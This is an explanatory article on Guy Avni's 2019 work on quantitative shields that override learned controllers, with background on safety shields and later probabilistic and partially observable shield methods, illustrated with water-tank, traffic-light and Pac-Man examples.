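# Guy Avni's work on shields for learned controllers

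## Safety shields before Avni's work, 2015 to 2018

Guy Avni is a computer scientist at the University of Haifa who works on game theory and formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification. His main contribution to research on safe machine learning is a 2019 paper on shields. A shield is a small component placed between a learned controller and the system it controls. It checks each command and replaces some of them. Avni and his five co-authors assigned a penalty to each replacement and studied when the benefit of replacing a command outweighs the penalty.

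Avni did his doctorate with Orna Kupferman at the Hebrew University and then held a postdoctoral position with Thomas Henzinger at IST Austria, a research institute near Vienna. *Avni Guy, Dr*, a profile from Carmel, the University of Haifa's economic corporation, dates the doctorate to 2016 and lists his stay in Austria as four years. Shields are a small part of his output. The largest group of papers on the University of Haifa's list of his publications is about bidding games, in which players bid for the right to move next.

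Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer, Robert Könighofer and Chao Wang introduced shields in 2015. In 2017 and 2018, a group led by Mohammed Alshiekh that included Bloem and Bettina Könighofer adapted them to machine learning. Avni did not co-write these founding papers. Bloem and Bettina Könighofer, both at Graz University of Technology, became his co-authors in 2019 on a paper that builds on this earlier work.

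### Learning, rules and games

A controller reads the state of a system, which engineers call the plant, and issues a command at each step. Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. Its usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action, and a reward for each step. The learner looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, with the highest expected return

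R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later ones. Nothing in this aim forbids a disaster. A crash lowers the return, but a learner without outside help has to crash to find that out, and a fully trained policy may still accept a small chance of a crash in exchange for a large gain elsewhere.

Formal methods start from rules. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines it more precisely: every run that violates the property has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. Examples are "two crossing roads never both have a green light" and "a valve, once opened, stays open for at least three seconds". A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance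 that every queue of cars gets a green light. No finite part of a run can violate this property, because the green light may still come.

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller that provably meets such a specification. In a talk titled *Shield Synthesis for AI*, Könighofer (2019) explained that synthesis gives guarantees but needs a full specification, which is long and hard to write, while learning gives highly optimised behaviour with no guarantee. To combine the two, engineers write down only the few critical rules, synthesise a shield that enforces them, and leave everything else to the learner.

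Synthesis treats the task as a game between two players. The system picks an action in each state, and the environment, which represents the plant, picks any next state that the action could lead to. In a safety game, the system wins if play stays in safe states forever. The game does not use the MDP's probabilities, so a one-in-a-million outcome counts as much as a likely one.

A short loop solves the game. Start with W₀, the set of all safe states. From each set Wᵢ form the next by keeping only the states with at least one action that surely stays inside:

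Wᵢ₊₁ = { s ∈ Wᵢ : for some action, every possible next state from s lies in Wᵢ }

Because there are finitely many states, the sets eventually stop shrinking. The final set is the winning region W. In each state of W, the shield allows exactly those actions whose every possible outcome lies in W. In the summer-school lecture *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems*, Ehlers (2019), one of Alshiekh's co-authors, does the equivalent computation by growing the set of losing states until no more can be added.

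A hypothetical water tank illustrates the loop. Its level is a whole number, and levels 1 to 4 are safe. In each step, the level changes by 0, +1 or +2 if the valve is open, and by 0 or −1 if it is closed.

| Level | Next level if open | Next level if closed | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | must open |
| 2 | 2, 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | allows both |
| 3 | 3, 4 or 5 | 2 or 3 | must close |
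| 4 | 4, 5 or 6 | 3 or 4 | must close |

Every level has an action that is guaranteed to keep the level between 1 and 4, so the first pass removes nothing and W contains all four levels. The shield overrides the controller if it opens the valve at level 3, but allows any action at level 2.

Now suppose that only levels 1 and 2 are safe. At level 1 a closed valve may let the tank fall to 0 and an open one may raise it to 3, so the first pass removes level 1. Level 2 survives that pass, because closing the valve there leads only to 1 or 2. On the second pass level 1 has gone, closing at level 2 may lead to it, and opening may overshoot, so level 2 goes as well. W is empty and no shield exists, however good the controller. (One more safe level would be enough: with 1 to 3 safe, the shield opens at 1 and closes at 2 and 3.)

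Level 2 is safe, and so is every level that can follow it with the valve closed, but the level one step later can be unsafe. In the 2018 AAAI version of their paper, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before it reaches the edge, when nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Shields for hardware, 2015

In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues designed shields for hardware rather than learned controllers. Some hardware designs are too large to verify, and some come from outside suppliers without source code. A shield reads such a design's inputs and outputs, and if an output breaks a given set of rules, the shield corrects it within the same time step. Earlier enforcement methods for software could halt a program or delay its actions until they proved harmless, but a hardware shield can do neither. Building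 a shield does not require knowing how the design works inside, so the effort depends only on the rules.

Bloem and colleagues use the traffic lights at a crossing between a highway and a farm road as their running example. The lights must follow three rules. The two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. A shield that always showed red on both roads would obey all three rules, so Bloem and colleagues also require minimum interference. The shield may change the design's output only once the design has made a violation unavoidable under worst-case future inputs, and it must then change the output as little as possible.

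It is less obvious what a shield should do after it corrects an output. Bloem and colleagues planted a rare bug in a traffic controller, which made it switch green straight from the farm road to the highway. The shield showed red on both roads for that step. The intended output could have been red on both roads or green on the farm road, and the controller's next legal outputs differ in the two cases. Under a principle the researchers call "innocent until proved guilty", the shield tracks both possibilities and drops one when later outputs rule it out. In the test this took one step, after which the controller's commands went through unchanged. Leaving the farm road green during the correction would also have been legal, but it would have forced a second correction immediately afterwards.

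They call a shield k-stabilising if it departs from the design's output for at most k consecutive steps after an error. The definition assumes that errors are rare. If a second error occurs during the recovery period, the shield switches permanently to a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its own departures. In a variant of the construction, the count restarts instead. Some rules have no k-stabilising shield for any k. For example, a rule might require the design to follow one of two output patterns from the first step onward. If the design's first output fits neither, the shield has to choose a pattern before it can tell which one the design will follow. If the design then follows the other, the shield has to keep correcting it indefinitely. *Shield synthesis*, a longer journal treatment by Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017), kept the aim of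 handing control back as soon as possible.

The traffic shield took a fraction of a second to compute and used 41 logic gates and 5 memory cells. Shields for larger sets of rules were harder to compute. For a component that allocates access to a chip's data bus, one set whose automaton had 12 states took 0.1 seconds, one with 18 states took 242 seconds, and three sets produced no result within an hour. Bloem and colleagues expected critical rules to be few and simple enough that computation time would not matter in practice, which is plausible for traffic lights but harder to judge in general.

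Early work on shields handled liveness, the requirement that something eventually happens, by setting a deadline. Replacing "eventually" with "within b steps" turns the requirement into a safety property. Computing time can rise steeply with the deadline. For one common pattern of rule, moving it from 12 steps to 16 raised the time from 5.4 seconds to 377. Ehlers notes that without a deadline there is no least restrictive shield. A shield that steps in after n postponements is always stricter than one that waits for n + 1, but a shield that waits forever fails. He therefore uses a counter to give the learner a fixed allowance of departures from a winning strategy, refilled each time the goal is reached. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) built shields for the wider class of properties that includes liveness without a deadline, with a parameter that adjusts the amount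 of interference while the system runs.

### Shields for learners, 2017 and 2018

A learner makes mistakes far more often than a chip, at least early in training, so an approach that assumes errors are rare does not suit it. Alshiekh and colleagues dropped the recovery period and used the winning region directly, much as in the tank example.

They describe two positions for the shield. Placed before the learner, it supplies a list of safe actions at each step, and the learner picks one. Placed after the learner, it passes on the learner's action if that is safe and otherwise substitutes another. The second arrangement also works for a controller that has already been trained, and the controller needs no information about the shield. The conference version describes only the second arrangement.

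When the shield replaces an action during training, the learner can credit the reward to the action that the plant executed, but it also needs a rule for the action it proposed. One option is to penalise the proposed action, which teaches the learner to avoid it but does not guarantee that the final policy will. The other is to give it the same reward as the executed action. The learner may then keep proposing it indefinitely, which is harmless because the shield always replaces it. With either option, the shield has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the learner submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

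The shield guarantees that no run violates the safety property, during or after training, however slowly the learner improves. Learning algorithms proven to converge on ordinary MDPs still converge with a shield, because the plant and the shield together form another MDP. This argument applies only if the learner observes the shield's state as well as the plant's, and the rule for choosing substitute actions stays fixed over time.

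All of this depends on the abstraction, the simplified model of the plant on which the game is played. The model can be coarse and need not include the true probabilities, but it must include everything the real plant can do. If the plant once does something outside the model, the construction counts the game as won by the system, and the guarantee no longer holds from then on. Minimum interference is also relative to the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for each action the shield blocks, there is some MDP consistent with the abstraction in which that action would bring a real chance of violation, whatever the learner did next. The actual plant may not carry that risk, so a shield built from a coarser model blocks more harmless actions. They call the need for a model the method's main downside and argue that it is unavoidable. Ehlers adds that the shield needs perfect sensing of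 the plant's state, and that the size of abstractions is "a big problem" for physical systems.

Their water tank holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for three seconds. Solving the resulting game, which has 602 states, took less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. Two standard learning algorithms found the best policy both with and without the shield, but much sooner with it.

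In the conference paper, Alshiekh and colleagues added a version of the arcade game Pac-Man on a grid of 18 by 5 squares, where the learner had to visit every square without meeting a moving ghost. Computing the shield took under 7 seconds. The shielded learner cleared the maze from the first episode on, while the unshielded learner collided with the ghost and collected penalties. The proof already guarantees that a shielded learner avoids collisions if the model is correct, so the experiments are informative mainly about the speed and quality of learning. Those results were good but not uniform. In the 2017 version, Alshiekh and colleagues reported that a shield left the learner's performance in the submarine game Seaquest unchanged. On a 15-by-9 grid with a moving obstacle, the learner found the best path in only one of the five set-ups, in which the shield accepted a ranking of three actions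 and gave no penalties for corrections.

For a safety property, the rule and the model together determine when a shield must act. But much of what matters at a road junction is not a safety property. For example, a learned controller breaks no rule if it gives green to a road with two waiting cars while eight wait on the road that crosses it. An engineer could add a rule that no queue may exceed seven cars, but the shield would then do nothing to shorten a queue of seven, and would override the controller to prevent an eighth car regardless of the consequences. If heavy traffic can push a queue past seven whatever the lights show, the winning region is empty, as it was for the tank with two safe levels. Minimum interference does not help, because it only selects among shields that all prevent the same violation. A shield needs a common measure to weigh waiting times against overruling a usually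 competent controller, and the penalty on interference in Avni's 2019 paper was meant to provide one.

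## The 2019 quantitative shield: putting a price on interference

In *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers Through Quantitative Games*, Avni, Bloem and colleagues (2019) gave the shield two ongoing penalties to minimise together, one for bad behaviour of the plant and one for overruling the controller. They presented the paper at Computer Aided Verification, a formal methods conference, in New York in July 2019. Their main example is again a road junction, but the aim is now to keep waiting times low.

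Avni and his co-authors had practical reasons for wanting such a shield. A learned controller may do badly in traffic unlike its training data, and adding a feature usually means retraining the whole controller, with side effects that are hard to predict. A shield can change the junction's behaviour without anyone modifying the controller.

### Two scores and a weight

In this paper, the shield works on an MDP that abstracts the plant. For the junction, a state lists the number of cars waiting in the north, east, south and west queues, with each count capped at k. The two commands are green for north-south and green for east-west. In each step, one car leaves each queue that has green, and then each queue gains a car with probability 1/2. With a cap of 6, a north-south green changes the state (3, 5, 2, 1) to (2, 5, 1, 1) before any cars arrive. If a car then arrives from the east only, the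 next state is (2, 6, 1, 1). While the east light stays red, further arrivals there leave the count at 6.

Weighted automata supply the costs. A weighted automaton is a finite-state machine that reads a run step by step and charges a cost for each step. The value of an infinite run is its long-run average cost:

value = limit of (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n as n grows

(If the averages never settle, the definition takes the lowest value to which they keep returning.)

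The behavioural score, Beh, depends on the plant's states and the commands it executes. The interference score, Int, depends on the command the controller proposed and the one the shield passed on. In its simplest form, Int adds a penalty of 1 whenever the two differ, so its average is the fraction of steps in which the shield interferes. Because an automaton has memory, it can also double the penalty for a second override in a row, or penalise lights that change too often.

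A weight λ between 0 and 1 combines the scores. The value of a shield is the highest expected cost that any controller could inflict on it:

value of shield = sup over all controllers of E[ λ·Int + (1 − λ)·Beh ]

An optimal shield minimizes this value. Avni and colleagues suggest a low λ for a poor controller, which reduces the penalty for overriding it, and a high λ for a good one. They merged the scores partly because no general algorithm was known for games that combine chance with two separate long-run averages, and even without chance, such games can require strategies with infinite memory.

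### From the game to a look-up table

To find an optimal shield, Avni and colleagues set up a game between the controller and the shield. In each round, the controller sees the state and proposes a command. The shield sees both and either keeps the command or replaces it. The cost of the round is λ times the interference cost plus (1 − λ) times the behavioural cost. The plant then moves to a random next state, with probabilities given by the abstraction, and a new round begins. The controller plays to maximise the long-run average cost, and the shield plays to minimise it.

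Unlike in the safety games behind earlier shields, the plant here follows known probabilities, and the hostile player is the controller.

Avni and his co-authors prove that both players have optimal strategies that need no memory of earlier rounds, and that an optimal strategy for the shield player gives an optimal shield. The right replacement therefore depends only on the plant's abstract state, the current states of the two automata and the proposed command. An engineer can compute every replacement in advance and store it in a table. If the abstraction has n₁ states and the automata have n₂ and n₃, the table has n₁ · n₂ · n₃ entries for each possible command. At run time, the shield only looks up one entry per step.

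In the experiments, the automata were so simple that they added nothing to the size. The table had 2,592 entries, which is 6⁴ × 2, for six possible counts in each of four queues and two commands. The paper gives the cap as 6, but counts from 0 to 6 would make seven values and 4,802 entries, so one of the two figures is probably off by one. The shield took up about 60 KB and the controller about 3 MB.

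Solving the game is the slowest step. Avni and colleagues used strategy iteration, which starts with some strategy and repeatedly improves it until it can't be improved further. This usually takes few rounds, but its worst-case running time is exponential, as it was for the best methods known in 2019. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open mathematical problems, which Fortnow (2026) described in *Open No More*. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue made for Fortnow's site, they include quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff and stochastic games, which have better worst-case bounds. Their running time grows faster than any fixed power of the game's size, but far more slowly than an exponential.

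Even a faster solver must process the whole abstraction, whose size multiplies with every queue added. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020), Pranger, Bloem and colleagues timed the 2019 program on a four-road junction. It took 1.5 seconds with a cap of 4, 14.3 seconds with a cap of 6 and 632 seconds with a cap of 9. With a cap of 10, it did not finish within their 900-second limit. Between caps of 6 and 9, the number of states grows about fourfold, but the time grew more than fortyfold.

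### A plant with one state

The effect of λ is easiest to see in a hypothetical plant that has only one state. The controller can issue a good command, which costs nothing, or a bad one, which costs b. Replacing the bad command with the good one costs c. After weighting, letting a bad command through costs (1 − λ)b and overriding it costs λc. The shield overrides exactly when λc < (1 − λ)b, which rearranges to

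λ < b / (b + c)

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 3/4.

| λ | Cost of letting it through | Cost of overriding | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | overrides |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | overrides |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | may do either |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | lets it through |

The worst possible controller issues the bad command at every step, so the smaller cost in each row is also the value of the optimal shield. A shield with λ = 0.5 uses the same table against a controller that errs once in a hundred steps, and overrides 1% of the commands.

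The threshold depends on the units. If b is a delay of 3 minutes and the engineer enters it as 180 seconds, the threshold moves from 3/4 to 180/181, although nothing about the junction has changed. A value of λ therefore means little without the costs it weighs. At a real junction, a command also has later costs through the queues it leaves, so the shield's designer has to solve the game instead of just comparing two numbers.

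### What the price means for safety

Once λ exceeds 3/4, the shield in this example lets every bad command through, whether "bad" means a delay or a crash. Avni and colleagues mention safety rules as a special case of their behavioural scores but do not work out how the weighting affects such a rule, though the effect follows from their definitions.

Suppose the score includes a penalty of 1,000,000 for a crash, applied once, in the step where it happens. After n steps, that crash adds 1,000,000/n to the average, and this amount shrinks to zero as n grows. Any finite number of crashes therefore has no effect on the long-run average, so an optimal shield may allow them all.

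An automaton with memory can repair this. After the first violation it moves to a state that it never leaves, and there it charges a penalty P at every step. Every run with a violation now has an average of P and every other run has an average of 0, so the expected behavioural score is P times the probability of a violation. The shield then minimises the worst case of

λ · (expected interference) + (1 − λ) · P · (probability of a violation)

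This penalizes crashes, but the optimal shield may still risk one. Suppose the controller's first command carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a crash, and the only safe alternative commits the shield to overriding one command in ten from then on. The safe alternative has a penalty of 0.1λ, and the risky command has an expected penalty of 0.001(1 − λ)P. With λ = 0.5, the optimal shield allows the risky command if P is below 100.

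A large enough penalty P rules out every avoidable violation, provided that λ is below 1. The game has finitely many memoryless strategies, so among the shields that permit violations, the worst-case probability of a violation has a minimum p > 0. Suppose that some shield prevents all violations and that an override costs at most 1. That shield's value is then at most λ, while any shield that permits violations has a value of at least (1 − λ)Pp. The safe shield therefore has the lower value whenever P is above λ / ((1 − λ)p). But p can be tiny in a large model, and an engineer who overestimates it will set the penalty too low.

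Removing the unsafe actions first is simpler. The engineer computes the winning region as for a safety shield, removes every action that leaves it, and minimises the average cost over the remaining actions. The shield then never allows a crash in the model, whatever the value of λ. The penalty is still useful where the winning region is empty, because a shield can make a violation less likely even when it cannot rule one out.

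*Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (2017) applies the same order to controllers for physical systems, which must first stay in a safe region and then keep a cost low. The controllers with the best guaranteed long-run average cost typically performed poorly in simulation. Controllers built for a discounted cost, in which later steps count for less, had weaker guarantees on the average but achieved better averages in practice. The 2019 framework also accepts discounted scores, under which a single crash would count, though less the later it came.

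### The traffic experiments

Avni and colleagues tested their shields in the traffic simulator SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility). They trained the controller for about an hour and a half with deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a neural network estimates the long-term reward of each command. In most tests, the controller ran two junctions at once. Its input was the number of approaching cars and their accumulated waiting time in each direction, and it chose one of four combinations of lights.

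Each junction had its own copy of the same small shield. In most experiments, the behavioural cost was the difference between the numbers of cars waiting north-south and east-west, and each override had a cost of 1. The researchers judged the results by a different measure, the total waiting time of all cars in the city. The theorem does not cover total waiting time, so the shields could have lengthened or shortened it.

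In the first experiment, the traffic resembled the training traffic and only λ varied. For most values, the shield intervened in well under 10% of steps. At low values, where the penalty for overriding the controller was small, it intervened more often and total waiting time increased, because a simple queue-balancer makes poorer decisions than the trained network. From λ = 0.5 upwards, the shield never intervened. At intermediate values such as 0.4, the controller and shield together did better than the controller alone, which surprised the researchers. They also did better than at low values of λ, where the shield intervened more often.

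The turning point of 0.5 applies only to that set-up, and the researchers found different ones in other set-ups. It is also hard to reconcile with the costs stated in the paper. A controller that kept north-south green forever would hold the imbalance in the abstraction at around ten cars, while an override costs only 1, so a shield that never intervened could not be optimal at λ = 0.5. The experiments probably scaled the two costs differently.

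The gain was larger in rush-hour traffic, which the controller had not been trained on. The researchers greatly increased the north-south flow, and the shield reduced waiting for most values of λ below 0.7. But they had built this shield to penalize cars in the north and south queues more heavily. The result therefore shows that an engineer who knows how traffic has changed can adapt the system without retraining it, but not that a shield can handle any unexpected change.

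Another test varied the training data. Six controllers learned to manage traffic on a main road with two side roads, each trained with a different share of through traffic, from 65% to 90%. Without a shield, the controller trained at 90% beat the one trained at 65% in every setting, including the 65% setting, which an engineer could hardly have predicted. With a shield, the gap between the best and worst controllers was much smaller, so a poor choice of training data mattered less.

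The most striking result involved a controller whose training had lacked variety. Without the shield, it ran well for about half of the simulation, then got stuck with the main road on red while the number of waiting cars soared. The shield kept traffic flowing by altering only 20 commands in the whole run. The researchers used the same queue-balancing score as before, without adding a rule that every direction must eventually get green.

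That recovery was observed in a simulation and does not prove liveness. Nor does a good score require liveness. If one car waits on the east road while steady traffic keeps exactly one car on the north road, the two directions balance and the cost is zero, but the car in the east may wait forever. Random arrivals would soon upset this balance in the abstraction, but real traffic may not follow the abstraction. A guarantee would require a score or rule that explicitly accounts for the starving queue.

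Two further experiments added aims that the controller lacked. In a city with four junctions, the controller minimised total waiting but let local queues build up, which the shields prevented. For bus priority, the researchers changed the abstraction so that each number gave a bus's position in its queue. The state (0, 3, 0, 1) means that a bus is third in line in the east and another is first in the west. The shield's penalty was the sum of these positions. At low values of λ, buses waited less and traffic as a whole waited more, so λ could be used to set how much priority buses got.

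### A hostile controller and a simplified road

One limit Avni and colleagues name is that their method treats the controller as an adversary. This protects against bugs but is crude, because a controller and its shield are usually built for similar goals. Suppose the controller gives green to the shorter queue now and would serve the longer one in the next step. The shield assumes the worst case, so it cannot rely on the second step and may override a harmless command.

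Stefan Pranger, Bloem and Könighofer, who also worked on the 2019 paper, tried a milder assumption in the 2020 paper, without Avni. They described the controller by probabilities estimated from its behavior. Only the shield then has choices to make, so the game becomes an ordinary MDP. The computation took 0.2 seconds with a cap of 10, where the older program had timed out, and 15 seconds with a cap of 30. The shields performed as well as those from the game, but the guarantee no longer holds if the controller behaves in ways the estimates do not predict.

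The other limit is the abstraction. The 2019 shield is optimal for its model of the junction, and Avni and colleagues state that this implies no guarantee for the real system. The model caps queue lengths. With a cap of 6, a queue of 40 cars is recorded as 6, so the shield may treat a badly lopsided junction as balanced. The model also treats arrivals as independent of the lights, although at a real junction they depend on the lights upstream, which other copies of the shield may be changing.

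Pranger and colleagues tested the effect of the cap by simulating a crossing whose controller switched the lights every 20 seconds. After 500 seconds, they shifted 65% of the traffic onto one road. The shield started with a cap of 3. With a high penalty for interference, it did not intervene at first because the capped counts hid how long the queues had become. The program raised the caps and re-estimated the probabilities every 500 seconds, and the shield began to intervene as the model improved. Waiting times eventually fell by orders of magnitude at all three penalties tested, though a fixed timer is easy to beat once traffic has shifted. These updates make the model more accurate but do not bound its remaining error. Avni's later work on learned abstractions looks for such bounds.

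## Shields for random and partly observed environments, 2018 to 2026

In her April 2019 talk, Könighofer listed four kinds of shield: safety shields, optimal shields, safety shields for several agents, and probabilistic safety shields. She placed her traffic-light work with Avni under "optimal"; the other three kinds each enforce a safety rule.

Shields for several agents also penalize interference. In a warehouse, a shield can often prevent a collision by correcting either of two robots. The designer can set a separate penalty for correcting each robot, and can require that the shield not correct the same robot repeatedly. These penalties only help to choose between safe corrections, whereas in the traffic shield a high penalty can rule out a correction altogether.

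Probabilistic shields are meant for environments where no shield can guarantee safety. Könighofer's example was the original Pac-Man game with all its ghosts. If the ghosts may move in any way, they can corner the player, so no action is certain to be safe.

### A limit on the risk of each action

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues modelled the ghosts as random instead of hostile. (A first version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, dates from 2018.) They watched each ghost in small mazes and counted how often it took each corridor, depending on roughly where the player was. They used these counts to set the probabilities in an MDP. Each state includes only the positions of the player and the ghosts and whose turn it is. The model leaves out the dots that the player collects because they affect the score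 but not the danger. For one maze, this reduced the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹².

A model checker, a program that computes how likely a model is to satisfy a specification, then rates the risk of each action. This risk is the probability that a ghost catches the player within ten steps if the player makes the safest choice at every later step. Jansen and colleagues stopped at ten steps partly to save computing time. They also found that in an endless game the ghosts are often certain to catch the player eventually, so the long-run risk doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones.

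The shield allows an action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ lowest risk of any action in s

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the safest action has a risk of 2%. The shield then allows risks of up to 4%, so it lets through an action with a risk of 3% and blocks one with a risk of 5%.

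The definition of δ limits the ratio between the two risks, although the paper's introduction reads as if it limited their difference. If some action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any, even one in a billion. If the safest action has a risk of 50%, a shield with δ = 0.5 blocks nothing, because twice that risk is 100%. The rule is therefore loosest where the player is in most danger. Jansen and colleagues allow the designer to raise δ to 1 in critical states, which solves the problem of looseness but not that of blocking tiny risks.

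They tested the shield with a basic learning algorithm over 300 training episodes in each maze.

| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield raised the average score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts the shielded player rarely or never won. The ghosts can take more than ten steps to surround the player, and by the time the danger falls within the horizon it may be too late to escape. Computing the shield for the largest maze took about five and a half hours on a single processor core.

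### How small risks add up

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a system that takes four steps. At each step, action A is safe and action B has a 10% chance of disaster. The total risk must not exceed 10%, so a controller may choose B at most once.

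The shields in the overview use a fixed limit on an action's risk instead of the ratio. With a limit of 10%, the shield allows B in the first step because the controller could choose A from then on. It allows B in every later step for the same reason. A controller that always chooses B has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

Könighofer and colleagues accept this weakness. A shield that recorded earlier risks could limit the total risk to 10%, but they regard such shields as conservative and hard to compute. Banning B works in this example, but in other models the same rule would leave the controller with no available action.

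Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no shield can avoid a compromise of this sort. Their counterexample amounts to a coin toss. After either result, the controller can choose a safe command or one that certainly ends in disaster, and the total risk must not exceed 50%. A controller that chooses disaster only after heads, or only after tails, is within the limit, but one that chooses it after both has a risk of 100%.

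In any one run, the shield observes only one result of the coin flip. If it blocks the disastrous command after heads, it interferes with a controller that was within the limit. If it allows the command after heads, it has to block it after tails, which interferes with the other acceptable controller. So no shield can enforce the limit on every controller and also leave every acceptable controller alone. A classical safety shield can do both only because its limit is zero.

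Heck and colleagues kept the limit but gave the controller less freedom. Their online shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it reviews the commands that the controller proposed and permits each one from then on if even the worst controller this would allow would stay within the limit. In the coin example, the first disastrous command proposed uses the whole allowance.

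One test was a power-management problem in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out. Without a shield, a controller trained only for reward had a 48% probability of reaching a bad state, while the limit was 5%. A variant of Jansen's shield, which limits the difference in risk instead of the ratio, blocked no actions, so the risk stayed at 48%. The online shield reduced the risk to 4.7% and still allowed 84% of the controller's actions, compared with 77% for a classical shield.

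The older type did better in the largest model, a drone delivery task with 87,000 states and a 20% risk limit. It kept the reward-seeking controller's risk to 14% and allowed 92% of the controller's actions, while the online shield allowed 73%. But an engineer could not have relied on this result in advance. The online shield's guarantee, however, holds only if the designer knows the whole MDP, including its probabilities.

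### A threshold compared with a price

Jansen and colleagues calculate risk in a probabilistic shield by assuming that every later choice will be the safest one available. In their 2019 calculation, Avni and colleagues assume instead that every later proposal from the controller will be as costly as possible. Few trained controllers behave in either way.

The two methods also measure different things. A risk threshold does not depend on how often the shield intervenes, so a shield can override every command without penalty. A penalty on long-run interference does not account for how risky the overridden commands are. Suppose two controllers each propose a risky command at every step, although a safe one is always available. One controller's commands each have a 0.1% chance of causing a crash, and the other's each have a 10% chance. Overriding every command incurs the same interference penalty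 in both cases.

A threshold of 5% allows the command with a 0.1% risk of a crash and blocks the one with a 10% risk. But it allows the 0.1% risk at every step, and after 1,000 steps the probability of a crash is about 63%.

A 2019 shield treats the two controllers alike if its behavioural score adds a penalty P at every step after a crash. If the shield never intervenes, either controller is certain to crash eventually, and the long-run cost is (1 − λ)P. If it always intervenes, the cost is λ. Neither expression depends on the chance of a crash per step. A discounted score would differ between the controllers, because the riskier one tends to crash sooner.

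Könighofer and Bloem co-authored both papers, yet Jansen and colleagues call using weights to balance safety and performance "often undesirable" and compare it to tuning a reward function by hand. Instead, they temporarily lower δ when the player stops making progress.

The 2025 overview likewise divides shields into those with absolute and those with probabilistic guarantees, and has no separate class for shields that are penalized for interfering. It cites the 2019 paper for a narrower point, that a controller need not learn an aim that the shield already enforces. One of its demonstrations still resembles the result that surprised Avni's group, that a moderate λ worked best for traffic. In this demonstration, a drone had to deliver a package in gusty wind. Könighofer and colleagues computed the drone's shields with TEMPEST, a program that Pranger and colleagues published in 2021. The drone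 learned faster and earned more reward with a risk limit of 3% or 5% than with no shield or a limit of zero. The zero limit forced it to take the long way round a building.

### When the shield cannot see the state

All these shields read the plant's state directly. If a detector at a junction missed cars, the 2019 shield would look up the wrong table entry. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses *probabilistic shield* in a second sense, for a method that combines noisy sensor readings with the controller's policy to produce a safer policy, without sorting actions into safe and unsafe.

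The usual model for limited sensing is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the controller receives only an observation, and several states can produce the same one. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built a shield for such models. It keeps a set B of all the states that the system could be in, given its past actions and observations. After an action a and an observation z, the new set is

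B′ = { s′ : some state in B can lead to s′ under a, and s′ can produce z }

The shield allows an action only if every set of states that could result from it is winning, meaning that some strategy is certain to avoid the bad states from there.

The shield has to check the whole set of states the system might be in, rather than each state separately. Suppose a robot must move left or right at each step, and its sensors show only that it is in one of two cells. One cell has a pit on its left and the other has a pit on its right. Each cell has a safe move, so a shield with full information could keep the robot safe. But no single move is safe in both cells, so the set of the two is losing. The shield has to steer the robot away earlier, before its position can become uncertain in this way.

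As in an ordinary safety game, probabilities don't matter, so the designer needs to know only which transitions can happen. If the model includes every real transition, a controller that keeps to the allowed actions never enters a bad state. Carr and colleagues also consider tasks in which the system must reach a target. For these, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, since an extra one could make an unreachable target look reachable. The controller must also keep trying every allowed action. It then reaches the target with probability 1, though with no limit on how long this takes.

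In tests on six small grid worlds, an unshielded learner broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 out of 5,000 training episodes, while the shielded learner never broke it. Giving the learner the set of possible states without the shield did not make it safe.

Carr and colleagues also tried removing the shield partway through training. The learner committed 1,867 violations after they switched it off abruptly at 1,000 episodes, compared with 27 when they phased it out gradually. A learner can evidently pick up much, but not all, of the safe behavior that a shield enforces.

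The same approach would be hard to apply to Avni's shield. To weigh waiting times against interference, the shield would need the probability of each possible state, which a set of states alone does not include. Carr and colleagues point out that finding the policy with the highest expected reward in a POMDP is in general undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case. Avoiding bad states with certainty is decidable, though it takes a lot of computation.

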